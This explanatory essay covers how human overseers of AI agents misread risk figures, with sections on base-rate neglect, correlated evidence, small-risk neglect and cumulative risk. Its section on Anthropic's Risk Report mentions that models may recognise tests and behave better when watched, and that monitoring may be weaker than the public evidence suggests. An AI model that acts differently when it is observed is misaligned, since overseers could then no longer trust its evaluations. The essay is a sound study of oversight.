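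People respond to the reason for an AI's uncertainty, though not always in the most useful way. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. They relied on it less when it disclosed either kind of uncertainty, but randomness in the data reduced their reliance more than gaps in the model's knowledge did. But an overseer with time to investigate has more reason to pause over gaps in knowledge, because further checking can fill them but cannot remove randomness.

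### A "low" risk on inadequate evidence

The same distinction arises when a company assesses the danger of its own AI. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low" in February, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

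METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

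A person can agree with a rating and still find the evidence for it inadequate. An intelligence analyst, for example, might write "low risk, low confidence". Someone who sees only "low risk" may take it as a reason to stop looking, even though the low confidence is a reason to look harder.

The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities could become wrong with the next, more capable model, even if the safeguards don't change.

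In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed, but it had also seen material that was not public, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not tell from the word "low" how close the models were to this threshold, at which Anthropic had planned to be more concerned.

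### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Weak evidence matters most when the stated probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and even careful arguments turn out to be flawed far more often than one time in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the report gives P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The reader needs P(X):

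P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an AI agent puts the risk that a command will destroy a company's data at one in a million. The overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent's analysis is flawed, perhaps because it misread which server the command would run on. If the analysis is flawed, the overseer puts the risk at 1%. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

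The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Refining the agent's estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw in the analysis would cut it almost in half.

An overseer who treats all small risks as zero will see no difference between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, but the difference can reverse a decision. Suppose running a command saves $1,000 but might destroy data worth $50 million. Running it gains $950 on average if the chance of losing the data is one in a million, but loses about $4,000 on average if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

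Both 1% figures in this calculation are judgments, and the accuracy of the answer depends on them. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know these quantities accurately, but argue that even crude values are enough to change how a tiny estimate should be read. The base rate is a reasonable starting point for the risk under a flawed analysis. If the analysis is worthless, the overseer knows only what they knew before it, so if 1% of the agent's commands do harm, the risk is 1%.

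To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often careful people make mistakes. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates don't come from AI systems, but they make it hard to justify assuming that the chance of a flaw is zero.

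Ord and colleagues describe three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly to the case, or the calculations may contain a mistake. The argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so the probabilities multiply. With a 99.9% chance that the theory is adequate, a 99% chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and a 99% chance that the calculations are correct, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 2%. Checking the arithmetic again reduces only the third risk. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

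Doubt about an argument should make an estimate in the middle of the scale less certain without making it higher, since the true risk could just as well be lower. But when the stated risk is one in a million, practically any other value is higher, so doubt should raise the estimate. The same reasoning lowers estimates very close to 100%. An agent that gives its repair a 99.999% chance of working has left out the chance that its analysis is wrong.

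Another worry is that this reasoning could block any action, because no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues reply that the remaining risk may be small enough to accept given the stakes. They write that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. A second argument also helps if its flaws are unrelated to those of the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the risk is one in a million if either argument is sound and 1% if both are flawed. The total risk is about two in a million, compared with about 1 in 10,000 with only one argument.

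Most of that improvement depends on the flaws being unrelated. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and tests of the models' behaviour. Four independent arguments of moderate strength can add up to a strong one. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones could both be misleading for the same reason. An overseer who asks the same AI model to check its own one-in-a-million estimate has a similar problem, because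 whatever led the model to misread the server's name may do so again.

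## Ignoring how common the problem is

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which would do harm. A separate AI system checks each one and flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. An overseer who sees a flag might conclude that the action is about 90% likely to do harm. The actual probability is about 4%, because harmless actions are so common that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common an outcome is.

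### Bayes' rule

The easiest way to get the right answer is to count.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 209 | about 9,791 | 10,000 |

Of the 209 flagged actions, 9 are harmful, which is 4.3%. Of the 9,791 that pass the check, one is harmful, or about 0.01%.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities. If H means that an action is harmful and F means that the checker flags it, then:

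P(H|F) = P(F|H) × P(H) / [P(F|H) × P(H) + P(F|not H) × P(not H)]

= 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, whether harmful or not. The checker's 90% is P(F|H), the chance that a harmful action is flagged, but the overseer needs P(H|F), the chance that a flagged action is harmful.

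The rule is shorter in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × P(F|H) / P(F|not H)

Before the check, the odds that an action is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A harmful action is 45 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (0.9 / 0.02), so the odds after a flag are 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. The flag is strong evidence, but harmful actions are so rare that a flagged action is still probably harmless.

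Whether the mistake changes a decision depends on the stakes. In the earlier examples, the break-even probability is 0.5%, so the overseer should reject a flagged action whether the risk is 4% or 90%. But if an action gains $10,000 when it works and loses $90,000 when it does harm, the break-even probability is 10%, and approving a flagged action gains about $5,700 on average. An overseer who reads every flag as a 90% risk rejects all 209 and gives up about $1.2 million. An overseer who gets used to false alarms may also make the opposite mistake and start approving flagged actions out of habit.

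### The classic experiments

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated base-rate neglect in 1973. They showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person described was to be an engineer. Some participants read that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read the reverse. The first participants' answers averaged 55%, and the others' averaged 50%. By Bayes' rule, the first participants' odds should have been more than five times the others', however informative the sketches were.

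Medical training does not prevent the mistake. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is positive for 5% of healthy people. If the test never misses a case, someone with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Of the 60, 11 gave that answer and 27 said 95%. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) cites the study as an example of a reversal, in which doctors confuse how often sick people test positive with how often people who test positive are sick.

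People can ignore the base rate partly or completely. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) models this by raising the base-rate odds to a power λ between 0 and 1. A person with λ = 1 follows Bayes' rule, and one with λ = 0 ignores the base rate. If a disease affects 15% of people and a test is 80% accurate, the probability of disease after a positive result is 41%, but most people say 80%. Someone with λ = 0.5 would say 63%.

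Partly neglecting the base rate causes larger errors when harm is rare. In the example of the 10,000 actions, an overseer with λ = 0.5 would put the risk after a flag at 59%, when it is 4%. But people vary a lot in how they use the base rate. In an experiment by Kong and colleagues, some participants ignored it, some came close to Bayes' rule, and some reported only the base rate. A display that lowered every number to correct for neglect would therefore mislead readers who already use the base rate.

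Researchers also disagree about how general the error is. Shavit notes that Koehler questioned in 1996 whether it was universal. Shavit adds that most demonstrations use low base rates, which is why Stengård and colleagues tested a much wider range of problems in 2022. But overseers probably face low base rates most of the time, since few people would keep using an agent that often did harm.

People can also overlook how often a warning is given. Suppose one checker flags 24 actions, of which 18 do harm, and another flags 8, of which 6 do harm. Both checkers' warnings are right 75% of the time. Experiments since about 1980 have found that people judge a frequent sign to be a stronger predictor than an equally accurate rare one. An overseer who remembers 18 correct warnings from one checker and 6 from the other may therefore think the first is more accurate.

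### When the number already includes the base rate

Some probabilities already account for the base rate, and an overseer should not adjust them again. If a well-calibrated checker reports "4% chance of harm", that figure already reflects how rare harm is. An overseer who combines the 4% with the base rate of 1 in 1,000 counts the base rate twice and gets a risk of about 1 in 24,000, which is low enough to make almost any action look safe.

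Readers can tell whether a percentage accounts for how common a problem is by checking what it is a percentage of. "The checker catches 90% of harmful actions" leaves out how rare harmful actions are, because it counts only those actions. A figure such as "4% of flagged actions do harm" needs no correction, because it is a percentage of all flagged actions and so already reflects that rarity.

A calibrated probability does need adjusting when the system moves to a place where the base rate is different. Suppose a company calibrates a checker on actions of which 10% are harmful, then uses it where only 1% are. The correction is:

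adjusted odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The old base-rate odds are 1 to 9 and the new ones are 1 to 99, so the overseer divides the stated odds by 11. A stated 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 11, or about 8%.

Counting gives the same result. Of 10,000 actions in the original setting, 1,000 are harmful and 9,000 are harmless. If 100 of each get a score of 50%, that is one in ten of the harmful actions and one in ninety of the harmless ones. The new setting has 100 harmful actions and 9,900 harmless ones. At the same rates, 10 harmful and 110 harmless actions get a score of 50%, so only 8.3% of the actions with that score are harmful.

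| Stated probability of harm, calibrated at a 10% base rate | Correct probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 99% | 90% |

Kong and colleagues write Bayes' rule in logarithms of odds, where the base rate is a separate term in a sum. Correcting a score for a new setting then means subtracting the old base-rate term and adding the new one. This assumes that harmful actions look the same in both settings, that harmless ones do too, and that only the proportion of each has changed. If the new setting also has new kinds of harm, the formula won't fix the score, and the company has to test the checker again.

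The adjustment can be very large for a system that developers calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 90% from such a system corresponds to a risk of about 0.9%.

### Advice from an AI trained on the wrong mix

Few users know what mix of cases an AI system learned from, so they may have to infer it from the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle this. They asked 46 people in Britain to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms the three diseases share. Participants had read that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

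Each person used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data that was about 90% dengue. Because the researchers picked the cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time, any difference in how people used them came from the pattern of the errors.

People relied much less on the tool trained mostly on dengue than on the balanced one. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time, compared with 58%. They had apparently noticed that the tool was skewed and ignored most of its advice, both good and bad.

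Yet the skewed advice still doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice. Over the 60 cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw the advice on a case, though the researchers added this analysis after registering their plan.

von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants showed little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start, because they chose it less often than a cold. But they still chose it about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, which is a lot for a disease they had just read was very rare. The test was also an odd one, because the patients did not follow the base rates in the instructions. With the balanced tool, the three diseases came up about equally often, so a participant who took the instructions seriously would have done badly.

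### Radiologists with an AI's second opinion

Professionals also have trouble combining an AI's probability with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined judgment of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

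The AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18% when they could see its numbers. They did better when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero and worse when its probability was somewhere in the middle, and these effects cancelled out.

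To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's evidence, counting from the AI only what their own reading does not already contain. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26. In the version that fitted best, they also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

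Underweighting the AI cannot explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Treating the AI as independent evidence can move the estimate the wrong way. Suppose that 10% of X-rays show a certain condition, and that for one X-ray a radiologist puts the chance at 50% and the AI gives 30%. Compared with the base rate of 10%, the AI's number looks like evidence for the condition, and a radiologist with the weights above would raise the estimate to 59%. But if the AI usually gives a higher number to X-rays that look this suspicious, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

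In 22.5% of the readings, the correct adjustment and the one that assumes independence pointed in opposite directions, and in those cases the AI made the radiologists less accurate. Still, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Based on their results, Agarwal and colleagues suggest leaving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. They leave open whether the findings apply to generative AI, which can explain its reasoning and answer questions.

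### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* how much independence matters when a problem is rare. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI looks at exactly the same signs as the doctor and always agrees, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%, so a doctor who treats the two flags as independent will overestimate it by more than 75 percentage points.

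Real cases fall between these extremes, so Amin and colleagues built a model in which the overlap can vary. A person and an AI each estimate some quantity by averaging a number of equally informative cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has (it is unrelated to the λ for base-rate neglect). The person combines the two averages as if no cue appeared in both. If a is the number of cues the AI has, and T is the total that the person thinks they have, including what their background knowledge is worth, then:

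average squared error = 1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is what the error would be if all the cues were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose the person has 10 cues and background knowledge worth another 10. Their error when working alone is 1/20, or 0.050. The AI has 5 cues, 4 of which the person already has, so λ is 0.8. The person now counts 25 cues, and the error rises to 0.053. If they had allowed for the overlap, it would have fallen slightly, to 0.049. Counting the old information twice reduced their accuracy more than the AI's new information improved it.

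In the model, the AI's advice always helps when the person already knows less than half of the AI's information. Above one half, a weak AI makes the person's judgment worse, and as the overlap grows, the AI has to be stronger to help. This result is theoretical and leaves out the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found. It suggests that an AI's reasons can matter as much to an overseer as the probability it gives. If an overseer is already worried because a script deletes files, a warning that cites the deletion should barely change their estimate, while a warning that the script is running on the wrong server should change it a lot.

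### Counts instead of percentages

The best-known remedy for base-rate neglect is to replace conditional percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group of cases, such as "9 of the 209 flagged actions". In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems in both formats. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts.

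In one problem, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. A screening test is positive for 80 of those 100 and for 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* explains that the reader only has to see that 80 of the 1,030 women with positive tests have cancer, which is about 8%. The reader doesn't have to account for the base rate separately because the counts already include it.

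Learning to translate conditional probabilities into counts helps professionals too. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists in which 21% could work out what a positive mammogram meant before this training and 87% could afterwards.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that counts help. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, give the meta-analysis's estimates of how many people solve such problems:

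| Format | Text only | With a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 4% | 26% |
| Counts | 24% | 47% |

Adding a diagram to percentages helps about as much as replacing them with counts, and doing both works best.

### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people evolved to learn from events they could count, so they handle counts better than percentages. Counts also need less arithmetic. Other researchers argue that counts help only because they show which groups are part of which: the 9 harmful flagged actions are part of the 209 flagged ones, which are part of the 10,000. On this "nested sets" account, anything that makes the groups clear should help just as much.

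The benefit of diagrams fits the nested-sets account, as does a training study by Sirota and colleagues that Fenwick and colleagues review. Students taught with diagrams and the language of chances did as well as those taught with diagrams and counts. Sirota and colleagues also found that more realistic pictures of people did not help, although they should have if the mind were tuned to countable objects. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their account had included the relations between groups from the start.

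People seem to remember how to use counts better than how to use Bayes' formula. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put numbers into the formula and others to turn percentages into counts. Those taught the formula answered about 60% of questions correctly after training, but only about 20% five weeks later. Those taught to use counts answered 75% to 90% correctly, and their accuracy stayed high. People taught the formula stayed at about 70% when they were paid for correct answers, so motivation mattered too.

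### Why many readers still fail

Even with counts, about three in four people get these problems wrong, partly because many don't use the counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, to write down their working. When a problem gave counts, 49% converted them to probabilities before solving it, probably because they had learned that method at school.

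Converting counts to probabilities led to more wrong answers. In a problem about heroin addiction, 61% of the students who received counts and kept them were right, compared with 9% of those who switched to probabilities. Students chose their own method, so better students might have been more likely to stay with counts. But the group with the strongest mathematical training, which solved far more problems overall, used counts no more often than the rest.

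In a study of 342 students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that performance drops sharply when a problem takes more than one arithmetic step, even if each step is simple.

An AI system can do the arithmetic for the overseer. Nearly all of these experiments made people work out the answer, but a checker with a record of its past flags could report that 9 of the last 209 actions it flagged did harm. Fenwick and colleagues describe one study that comes close to this, in which Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students diagrams that already contained the answer, so they only had to find the right number. Even with their medical knowledge, the students succeeded only 73% of the time with a tree of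 percentages and 80% of the time with counts. An overseer given a finished number also still has the radiologists' problem of combining it with what they have already seen for themselves.

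## Treating small risks as zero

When harm is rare, an accurate estimate of the risk from a single action is usually small, such as 0.1%. People tend either to treat a risk that small as zero or to picture the harm and react as though it were likely. Both groups largely ignore the number itself, so each makes the same decision at 0.1% as at 0.9%.

In the earlier example, an action either gains $1,000 or loses $199,000, so it breaks even at a 0.5% risk of loss. An overseer who ignores a 0.9% risk and approves the action loses $800 on average, and one who rejects it at a 0.1% risk gives up an average gain of $800.

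Outside the laboratory, people commonly dismiss small risks and also commonly overreact to them. According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), firms in the chemical industry thought an accident like the one at Bhopal in 1984 so improbable beforehand that they did not consider it. Many people who live near proposed nuclear waste sites dismiss the risk as negligible. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe the opposite reaction, in which people respond to the emotional impact of an outcome and neglect its probability. People drive instead of flying, which raises their risk, and children miss Halloween because of extremely rare incidents with razor blades.

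### What people pay to avoid a 1% risk

Insurance is convenient for studying these reactions because the expected loss gives a benchmark for what the cover is worth. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where bids split between zero and amounts much higher than the expected loss of 4 cents.

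The split remained when the researchers raised the loss to $40, so it probably didn't arise just because four cents seemed too little to think about. It also lasted through 50 rounds of play, but people learn little about a 1% risk in that many rounds, since about three in five runs of that length contain no loss.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split in an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague instead of exact, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more.

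An earlier set of experiments seemed to show that people normally dismiss small risks. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) found that people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. In one game, participants imagined drawing a ball from an urn and losing points if it was blue. One urn had 1 blue ball among 1,000, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls among 1,000, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. Every urn had an expected loss of 1 point, which was also the insurance premium.

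This result has not held up well. In a later experiment, people earned about $60 in a quiz, then faced a gamble that could take some or all of it unless they bought insurance. They made 18 such choices, one of which counted for real. When the expected loss and the relative price of insurance stayed the same, they bought more insurance against the rarer losses, the reverse of the earlier pattern. So if people under-insure against disasters in everyday life, the low probability is unlikely to be the only reason.

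Theil found the same reversal in *To Insure or not to Insure?* He gave 118 students in Vienna much the same choices, but stated the probabilities per thousand, as insurers often do, and the losses in money. About 60% insured against the one-in-a-thousand loss, compared with 28% for the one-in-four loss. After pooling his data with three groups from earlier studies, he concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of using urns and points.

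People behaved fairly sensibly in other experiments. Ganderton, Brookshire and colleagues (2000) found no split into two groups, and their participants bought more insurance when losses were more likely or larger, or when cover was cheaper. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* reports a hurricane experiment in which 63% of participants made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice.

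Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the experiments measured. McClelland and colleagues asked how much people would pay, but several other experiments measured only whether people would buy at a given price. Someone who says yes at a fair price might be willing to pay only that much or ten times as much. Some of Theil's students may also have dismissed the risk, since 40% declined to insure against the rarest loss. Together, the results better support the claim that people differ widely in how they treat small risks than the claim that people generally neglect them. Two overseers who read the same 0.5% probability may therefore make opposite decisions.

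### Why people dismiss small risks

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, allows for one person to ignore a 1% risk and another to give it too much weight. In the theory, people first simplify their options and then weigh what is left. While simplifying, they may round probabilities or drop a very unlikely outcome altogether. If they keep the outcome, they give it more weight than its probability warrants.

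al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, point out that the standard formulas cover only the second stage. These formulas exaggerate small probabilities, and taken literally they imply that people will insure fully against any loss that is rare enough, even at a bad price. In fact, people tend to ignore extremely unlikely events.

Slovic and colleagues considered two explanations for why people neglect small risks. One was that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so a loss of 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as a loss of one. The other was a threshold of concern, a probability below which people refuse to protect themselves. The bids of zero in the later auctions fit the threshold better, because people who felt each additional loss less would bid below the expected loss but still above zero.

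Ignoring a small risk can also save effort. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that has a 0.01% chance of destroying $50,000 worth of data, and checking it would cost $20 of an engineer's time. The expected loss is only $5, so the check isn't worth making. But if the agent will propose 1,000 such actions, the total expected loss is $5,000, and a single check that covers all of them could easily be worth making. An overseer who considers each action separately will never see a reason to make that check.

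### Learning from a record without accidents

People also learn from experience to ignore rare harms, because most of the time the harm hasn't happened. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between two options. Half read the odds. The others had to discover them by clicking two buttons that produced sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before choosing for real money.

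In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. Across the six problems, people who read about a rare outcome generally chose as if it were more likely than it was, while those who learned by sampling chose as if it were less likely.

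Small samples are part of the reason. The typical student drew about 15 times per problem, divided between the two options, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples tend to produce this result. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance, about 392 will see that outcome once or never, 285 will see it twice, as expected, and 323 will see it more often.

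Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of up to 20% as rare. Overseers usually face smaller risks than that, which makes the problem worse. If an agent does harm once in every 1,000 actions, 82% of overseers who have approved 200 of its actions will have seen no harm. Even if they read that the risk is 0.1%, they may go by the 200 harmless actions they remember.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the true risk is 0.5% per action, an overseer still has about a 5% chance of seeing 600 harmless actions in a row. When no approved action has caused harm, a rough upper limit on the plausible risk is 3 divided by the number of approvals. After 200 approvals without harm, that limit is 1.5%, three times the break-even risk in the $1,000 example.

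People can also disagree about the same risk because they learned about it in different ways. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a high fever in up to one child in 1,000 and seizures in about one in 14,000. Parents read these figures, while doctors also remember many vaccinations that went well. Similarly, a new overseer who has only the probability may be too cautious about an agent that an experienced colleague approves without further checks.

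### How small risks add up

A risk that is small for one action can be large for a year's worth of them. Cumulative risk is the chance that at least one harm occurs over many separate decisions. If each action has a probability p of doing harm, the chance that one action is harmless is 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the next, the chance that all n actions are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

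chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 approvals at a 0.1% risk, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Risk per action | 10 approvals | 100 approvals | 1,000 approvals | 10,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each approval carries a 0.1% risk of harm, a thousand approvals lead to one harm on average. The chance of at least one harm is only about 63%, because some runs of 1,000 lead to none and others to two or more. The chance is about the same whenever a small risk multiplied by the number of approvals equals 1. That product is the expected number of harms, which is easy to confuse with the probability of harm.

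To keep the cumulative risk below a limit T, the formula can be turned around:

p < 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

Keeping the chance of any harm in 1,000 approvals under 5% requires a risk of about 0.005% per action. An overseer who treats both that figure and 0.1% as zero will miss that the second risk is twenty times larger.

When actions carry different risks, the chance that nothing goes wrong is the product of each action's chance of causing no harm, and a few risky actions can account for most of the total risk. Suppose 990 actions each have a 0.001% risk and ten each have a 1% risk. The chance of at least one harm is about 10%, and it would be 9.6% with the ten risky actions alone. Checking those ten carefully therefore does far more good than glancing at all 1,000.

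Repeated approvals can be worthwhile even when their cumulative risk is high. In the $1,000 example, 1,000 approvals at a 0.1% risk will probably cause at least one $199,000 loss, but together they still gain $800,000 on average. Cumulative risk should change the decision when the overseer could not absorb even one such loss.

### When failures share a cause

The formula assumes that failures are unrelated, but an agent's mistakes often have a common source, such as a misunderstood instruction or a faulty software update. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has misunderstood which files are backups. If it has, each of its actions has a 10% risk of doing harm; otherwise, its actions are safe. The risk per action is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 approvals is only about 1%, because harm can occur only if the agent has misunderstood.

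When the shared cause exists, about 100 actions do harm instead of one. The average number of harms over 1,000 approvals is the same in both cases, so an overseer who cares only about average results should make the same decision in both. An overseer who could recover from one $199,000 loss but not from a hundred has much more to fear from the shared cause.

A shared cause also changes what overseers can learn from early results. If the cause is a misunderstanding present from the start, a bad agent would be very unlikely to get through its first 50 actions without causing harm, so a short trial is informative. The first harm is also a reason to stop and look for the cause before approving anything else. But if a later update introduces the fault, overseers can learn little from the clean record that preceded it.

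Overseers often don't know how closely failures are related, but whatever the relationship, the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate risks. If each of 1,000 actions has a 0.005% risk of causing harm, the chance of any harm is at most 5%.

### Stating the risk over a longer period

People tend to underestimate how quickly repeated risks build up, so one remedy is to do the calculation for them. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested this in six online experiments. In the first, 1,076 people chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half read that the chance of a loss was 1% per play, while the others read an equivalent description of the same gamble, that the chance of at least one loss was 26% over 30 plays.

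In the first round, 58% of the people who saw 1% chose the certain loss, and showing people 26% instead raised that share by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, the increase was 15 points. The increase was only 6 points among people in flood-prone areas, and 72% of them bought insurance even when they saw the yearly risk.

The researchers had worried that people would start ignoring the longer-term figure once they had experience of their own. In the first five experiments, participants made the choice 15 times and were told after each round whether a loss had occurred. The figure's effect did not fade as rounds passed without a loss, but among residents of flood-prone areas it disappeared in the round immediately after a flood.

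These results show that people became more cautious, but not that they made better decisions. A certain loss of 45 cents equals the average loss from a 1% chance of losing $45, so neither choice was a mistake. When Chaudhry and colleagues made the insurance more expensive, fewer people bought it, but showing the longer-term figure still increased the number of buyers by about as much as before. An overseer who sees such figures may reject more actions of every kind, including those worth approving.

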